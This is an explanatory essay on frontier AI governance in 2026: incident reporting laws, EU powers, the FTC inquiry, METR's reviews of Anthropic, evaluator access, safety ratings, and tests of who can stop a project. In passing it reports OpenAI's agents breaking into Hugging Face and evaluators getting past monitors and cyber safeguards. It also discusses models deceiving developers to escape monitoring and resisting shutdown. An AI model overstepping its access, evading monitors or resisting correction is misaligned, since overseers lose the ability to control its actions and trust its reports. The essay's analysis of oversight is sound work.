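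Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Few events qualify, because most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the law required a report. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it gives companies no reason to look harder for incidents. One of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed from January to August.

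New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so bad publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

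Neither state routinely checks whether what a company publishes is true. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but enforcement depends on someone noticing that a statement is false. Illinois will come closer to routine checks in 2028, when yearly independent audits of large frontier developers begin under SB 315. That law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

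### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often best placed to notice that a developer is using a model before its tests are finished. SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who only uses the model would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report lawbreaking, but using a half-tested model may be reckless without being illegal.

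Neither law offers much protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, sometimes protect people who do this. They also protect contractors, but they are of little help to a researcher in San Francisco.

### The European Union's powers

The European Commission can learn about a model before its training ends. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a general-purpose model has met, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk", normally 10²⁵ operations used in training. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

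Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $68 billion in revenue, that is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation.

A voluntary code of practice specifies the details. Companies that sign it have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the kind of harm, and are generally expected to use outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

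These powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. The exemption for pre-market testing could cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. A developer might also respond to a withdrawal order by keeping the model for internal use. That would protect European customers, but the model could still help build its successor.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need a company's permission to see its files. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*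 (2026), it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so its staff can compare what a company told customers about safety with what employees told one another. This could reveal more than any published framework. But consumer protection law is not well suited to dangers that affect people who aren't customers, and the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

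### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. These promises are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

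The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should set minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

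Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before it must have any standards for the auditor to check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

That may undervalue the board meetings, which could give directors information that hadn't passed through the chief executive. The companies also have reasons to cooperate that aren't in the text. One vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the dates is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic.

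### METR's October review of misalignment risk

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer, including two of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report, published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its section on misalignment (when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) argues, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the rest.

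Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

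Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which should worry a company whose models are improving quickly. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version could have been too reassured.

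In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly divided verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

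### METR's November assessment of research speed

METR had much more access for its next review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

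To measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent speed of progress, as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
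| An analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The estimates cover well-defined tasks with measurable results, and the tests behind them are getting too easy for the best models.

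Under its safety framework, Anthropic crosses a threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

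The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. But the public wording suggested that Anthropic was clearly below its threshold, while the private wording allowed that the company might have passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read it and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

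Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. Anthropic had already written that it might "imminently" meet it, which suggests that METR at most hastened the announcement.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not say what that evidence showed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to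 their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which noted few important redactions. The difference is probably due to the subject, since a rival can learn more from how a company speeds up its research than from how it tests for misbehaviour.

Bot Mutiny lists several other problems that METR disclosed. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

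Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on that question. Jan Leike complained about this kind of division when he left OpenAI in 2024. A verified figure would have been better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a mission statement.

### Permanent access for evaluators

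In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access, and Sam Altman then made the same promise. The evaluators would check whether each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.

A METR team has since started work at Anthropic on these terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was then in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should be experts who neither own shares in nor depend on the company they evaluate.

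The arrangement has not yet been tested publicly. METR agreed to the October review before the announcement and had less access than the new terms provide, and the November assessment was already under way when Amodei made his promise. METR's known visits to OpenAI have been temporary. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

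Even temporary visits are an improvement on 2024. A post that year on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, said that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

Government evaluators may still be unable to check whether a company has fixed the problems they find. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

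### Evaluators who depend on consent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

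METR does lack authority. If its team saw engineers using a half-tested model, it could object, and perhaps later tell the public, but it could not make them stop. The charge that METR is too friendly is weaker, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. Anthropic would also attract suspicion if it expelled METR after promising permanent access. Evaluators can be useful even without power, because a company has to look through its own records to prepare for them. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident this way.

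A legal right of access would be more dependable. Illinois's audits may provide one from 2028, depending on what auditors can demand to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to obtain the unredacted November report and endorses another writer's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

### Disclosure that helps rivals

Anthropic's reason for its redactions is hard to dismiss, because publishing the methods that had doubled its speed could make the whole race faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. Giving more people access to secrets also creates more places to steal them from. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

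Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that it is enough to let a few trusted people see everything and publish only their conclusions. An accountant can publish a one-page opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's books, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore see the same evidence and disagree, and other researchers can't correct a mistaken judgement if they never see the evidence behind it.

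Cotra's argument is more persuasive for evidence about misalignment than for evidence about speed. Publishing an example of a monitor failing to catch a model would help other developers fix their monitors and would reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Anthropic left examples of this sort out of its public risk report in August. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it requires them to publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow.

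### Rules that age quickly

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon be too high, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. A 15-day deadline for reporting incidents may also be too long when a company's AI agents can do months of human work in that time. California's legislators anticipated some of this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

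The laws also avoid the problem by leaving most of the detail to each company's own framework, which the company can revise as the technology changes. But the company can also relax the framework when a rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its February and August risk reports, and METR assessed the August report against the new threshold. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, but doesn't require outside approval.

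## Ratings, surveys and proposed tests of who can stop a project

Few people have time to read every company's safety framework and compare it with the previous version, so some outside groups do this and publish grades. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models.

### Grades for governance

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, assigned the grades using evidence available by 3 June, most of it public, and a questionnaire that five companies answered.

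| Company | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Quality of whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0.0 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 | No |
| xAI | F | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 | No |
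| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 | No |

The governance grade is based on four indicators. One measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and the other three cover whistleblowing. The grade therefore reflects staff's ability to report a danger more than anyone's power to stop it.

The reviewers discussed who can stop a project under another heading, safety frameworks. They noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and that xAI's framework does not define who decides. They found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

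### How untested controls earn good marks

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. Google hasn't published its whistleblowing policy, for example, but the policy scored slightly higher than OpenAI's published one because Google described it in the questionnaire. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that in the past year it had tested withdrawing a model worldwide, including from its own staff, and had held a full emergency drill. Outsiders can't check this, but if the report is true, Z.ai has rehearsed a stop more thoroughly than most of its competitors.

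Anthropic received the only B for governance. The reviewers' evidence about its Long-Term Benefit Trust repeated the text of the 2025 edition, which lists the trust's powers but no occasion on which it used them against management. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the same month that it admitted its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but evidence collection had ended before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about the break-in.

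The grades reflect some of the companies' conduct as well as their documents. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising the company, although its written policy was reasonable.

The ratings also reflect the Future of Life Institute's own views. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The previous summer's edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), acknowledged that it judged Chinese companies by norms of self-governance that are much less prominent in China.

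Ratings may still encourage companies to publish more. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had too. California's whistleblower protections took effect in between, so the ratings may not be the reason.

### What experts, staff and the public want

Experts agreed early on about what a careful developer should do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists from AGI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and 51 replied. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* reported that 98 per cent agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities, hire people to attack them, and let third parties audit them. Agreeing did not commit the respondents to anything, and people already worried about AI were probably more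 likely to reply.

Companies have since adopted the parts of this advice they can carry out themselves. The leading developers test for dangerous capabilities, and five of the nine companies in the index have published safety frameworks. But according to the Future of Life Institute, almost none gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

Staff opinion is harder to measure. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition doesn't specify who should use the tools it asks for, and it can't show how many employees read it and disagreed. The Future of Life Institute suggests a better measure, an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70 per cent agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear".

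Polls of the American public find strong support for caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 adults that autumn, and 64 per cent said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5 per cent supported "fast, unregulated" development, but that wording would put off many people who want fewer rules. These questions were about speed and regulation, and people who want strict rules might still disagree about whether a director, a regulator or an international body should be able to stop a project.

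### The September 2026 statements

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest American developers endorsed slower progress within nine hours of one another, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei (2026) was the first, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted slower progress because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet.

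Amodei proposed three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach a global agreement. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis supported the direction but thought the details needed work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

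The leaders also said that none of them could slow down alone. That is a little too strong, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer and Anthropic later delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But a company can't slow its competitors alone, and this weakens the position of anyone inside the company who wants to stop.

Suppose two companies have similar models. The risk of a disaster is 5 per cent if both go ahead, 4 per cent if only one does, and 1 per cent if neither does. A company that stops alone reduces the risk by one percentage point and may lose its customers. If both stop, they reduce it by four points. Directors at both companies could therefore vote to continue even if they sincerely care about safety. To persuade them, a safety team would have to show that the model is dangerous and that stopping it would reduce the risk enough.

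Some companies have written this reasoning into their rules. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

One sceptical reading of the September statements is that they required little of those who made them. The only step Anthropic took alone was to admit evaluators, which does not itself slow anything. The Future of Life Institute had made a similar complaint in July about earlier calls for a pause, which did not define what would trigger one, what would end it or who would judge.

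Another reading is that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei gave this reading some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also conceded that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

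Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, argued that companies should get the engineering right instead of slowing down. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Anthropic's computing commitments are one example.

The statements are better evidence of what the leaders believe than of what their companies will do. Anthropic warned that its industry was moving dangerously fast when it was about to sell shares to the public, which risked putting off investors.

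### The test in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues responded to the statements in October with a paper that does not call for a slowdown. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish has no control.

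They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation can stop a project, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that choice, and what power do they have if they think it is wrong?
3. What will the organisation do if AI starts producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

Rosenbacke and colleagues would require each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. They would not count an answer that lacks any of the four.

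They demand that the power to stop a project be tested because unused powers can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

A named executive may choose whatever is easiest to defend, just as surgeons whose death rates are published may refuse the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the executive on whether they considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than on how the decision turned out.

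For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company builds a model every 90 days and its checkers need 120 days for each one. The checkers finish the first model 120 days after it is ready and the fourth 210 days after it is ready, by which time the company has built six. The researchers call such a backlog "review debt". They want each company to commit in advance to what its checkers must finish before the next step, though they don't think checking must always be faster than building.

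Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The authors predict that companies with good answers will sell more, because hospitals and banks will find those companies' models easier to defend. They may be right, but customers have so far shown little willingness to pay for other people's safety. The authors accept that if buyers don't ask the questions, the first company to answer will bear the cost and gain nothing.

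### The test applied to OpenAI

OpenAI is a good company to try this on because a lawsuit, a restructuring and a serious incident have made much about it public. The table draws on OpenAI's own statements, its agreement with California, testimony by Zico Kolter, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*.

| Question | Name | Date | Number | Used or tested stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
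| Who inside can stop a release? | Altman decides; Kolter chairs the committee that can halt it | October 2025 | Two formal requests for delay | Yes, on undisclosed dates |
| Who inside can stop staff using an unreleased model? | Unnamed on-call responders, for severe alerts | August 2026 | 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm | No public test of the new rule |
| Who outside can stop a release? | The US government; no named official | Summer 2026 | None | Yes, a limited first release of GPT-5.6 |
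| What if AI builds AI too fast to check? | None | None | None | A two-week pause, but no rule fixed in advance |

OpenAI has a better answer than many critics would expect on who can stop a release, although nobody has yet resisted Kolter's committee. Its answer on who can stop internal use is much weaker. The new rule covers severe alerts, and an engineer quietly using a partly tested model may not set one off. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. It also had no written policy of telling any authority when it found a model too dangerous to release.

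Governments can do more than Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest when they write that outsiders can't stop anything at most laboratories. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

Those interventions were improvised, but Congress may make them routine. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Like other checks tied to release, that requirement would not cover internal use.

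### Rules for models and rules for managers

Microsoft has concentrated on how its models behave. On 14 September it published a draft code of conduct for them and opened it to public comment for six weeks. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the code forbids the models from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their scope without authorisation, adopting goals nobody gave them, or hiding their reasoning from human auditors. THE Journal reported that month that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

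These rules matter because no one can shut down a model that can successfully resist. But they don't settle who at Microsoft should order a shutdown, or when, and a perfectly obedient model would also obey a reckless manager.

Other proposals try to make the managers more careful. Schuett recommended the three lines of defence, a structure common in banks. Product and research teams manage the risks they create, a separate risk team challenges those teams and sets limits, and internal auditors check whether the first two are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board instead of the chief executive. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he conceded that auditors add friction, may miss bad practices, and can fall under the influence of the managers they audit.

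Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and propose a supervisor based inside the company, with the power to stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a sealed test environment. All the developers would pay into a common fund for these supervisors, so that no company paid its own supervisor. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could kill astronauts.

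The two proposals would catch different mistakes. An internal auditor who checked which tests OpenAI's monitors covered could have noticed months earlier that the monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But when on-call staff let the agents continue in June, a quarterly audit would have come too late, and a supervisor could have helped only if someone had woken them.
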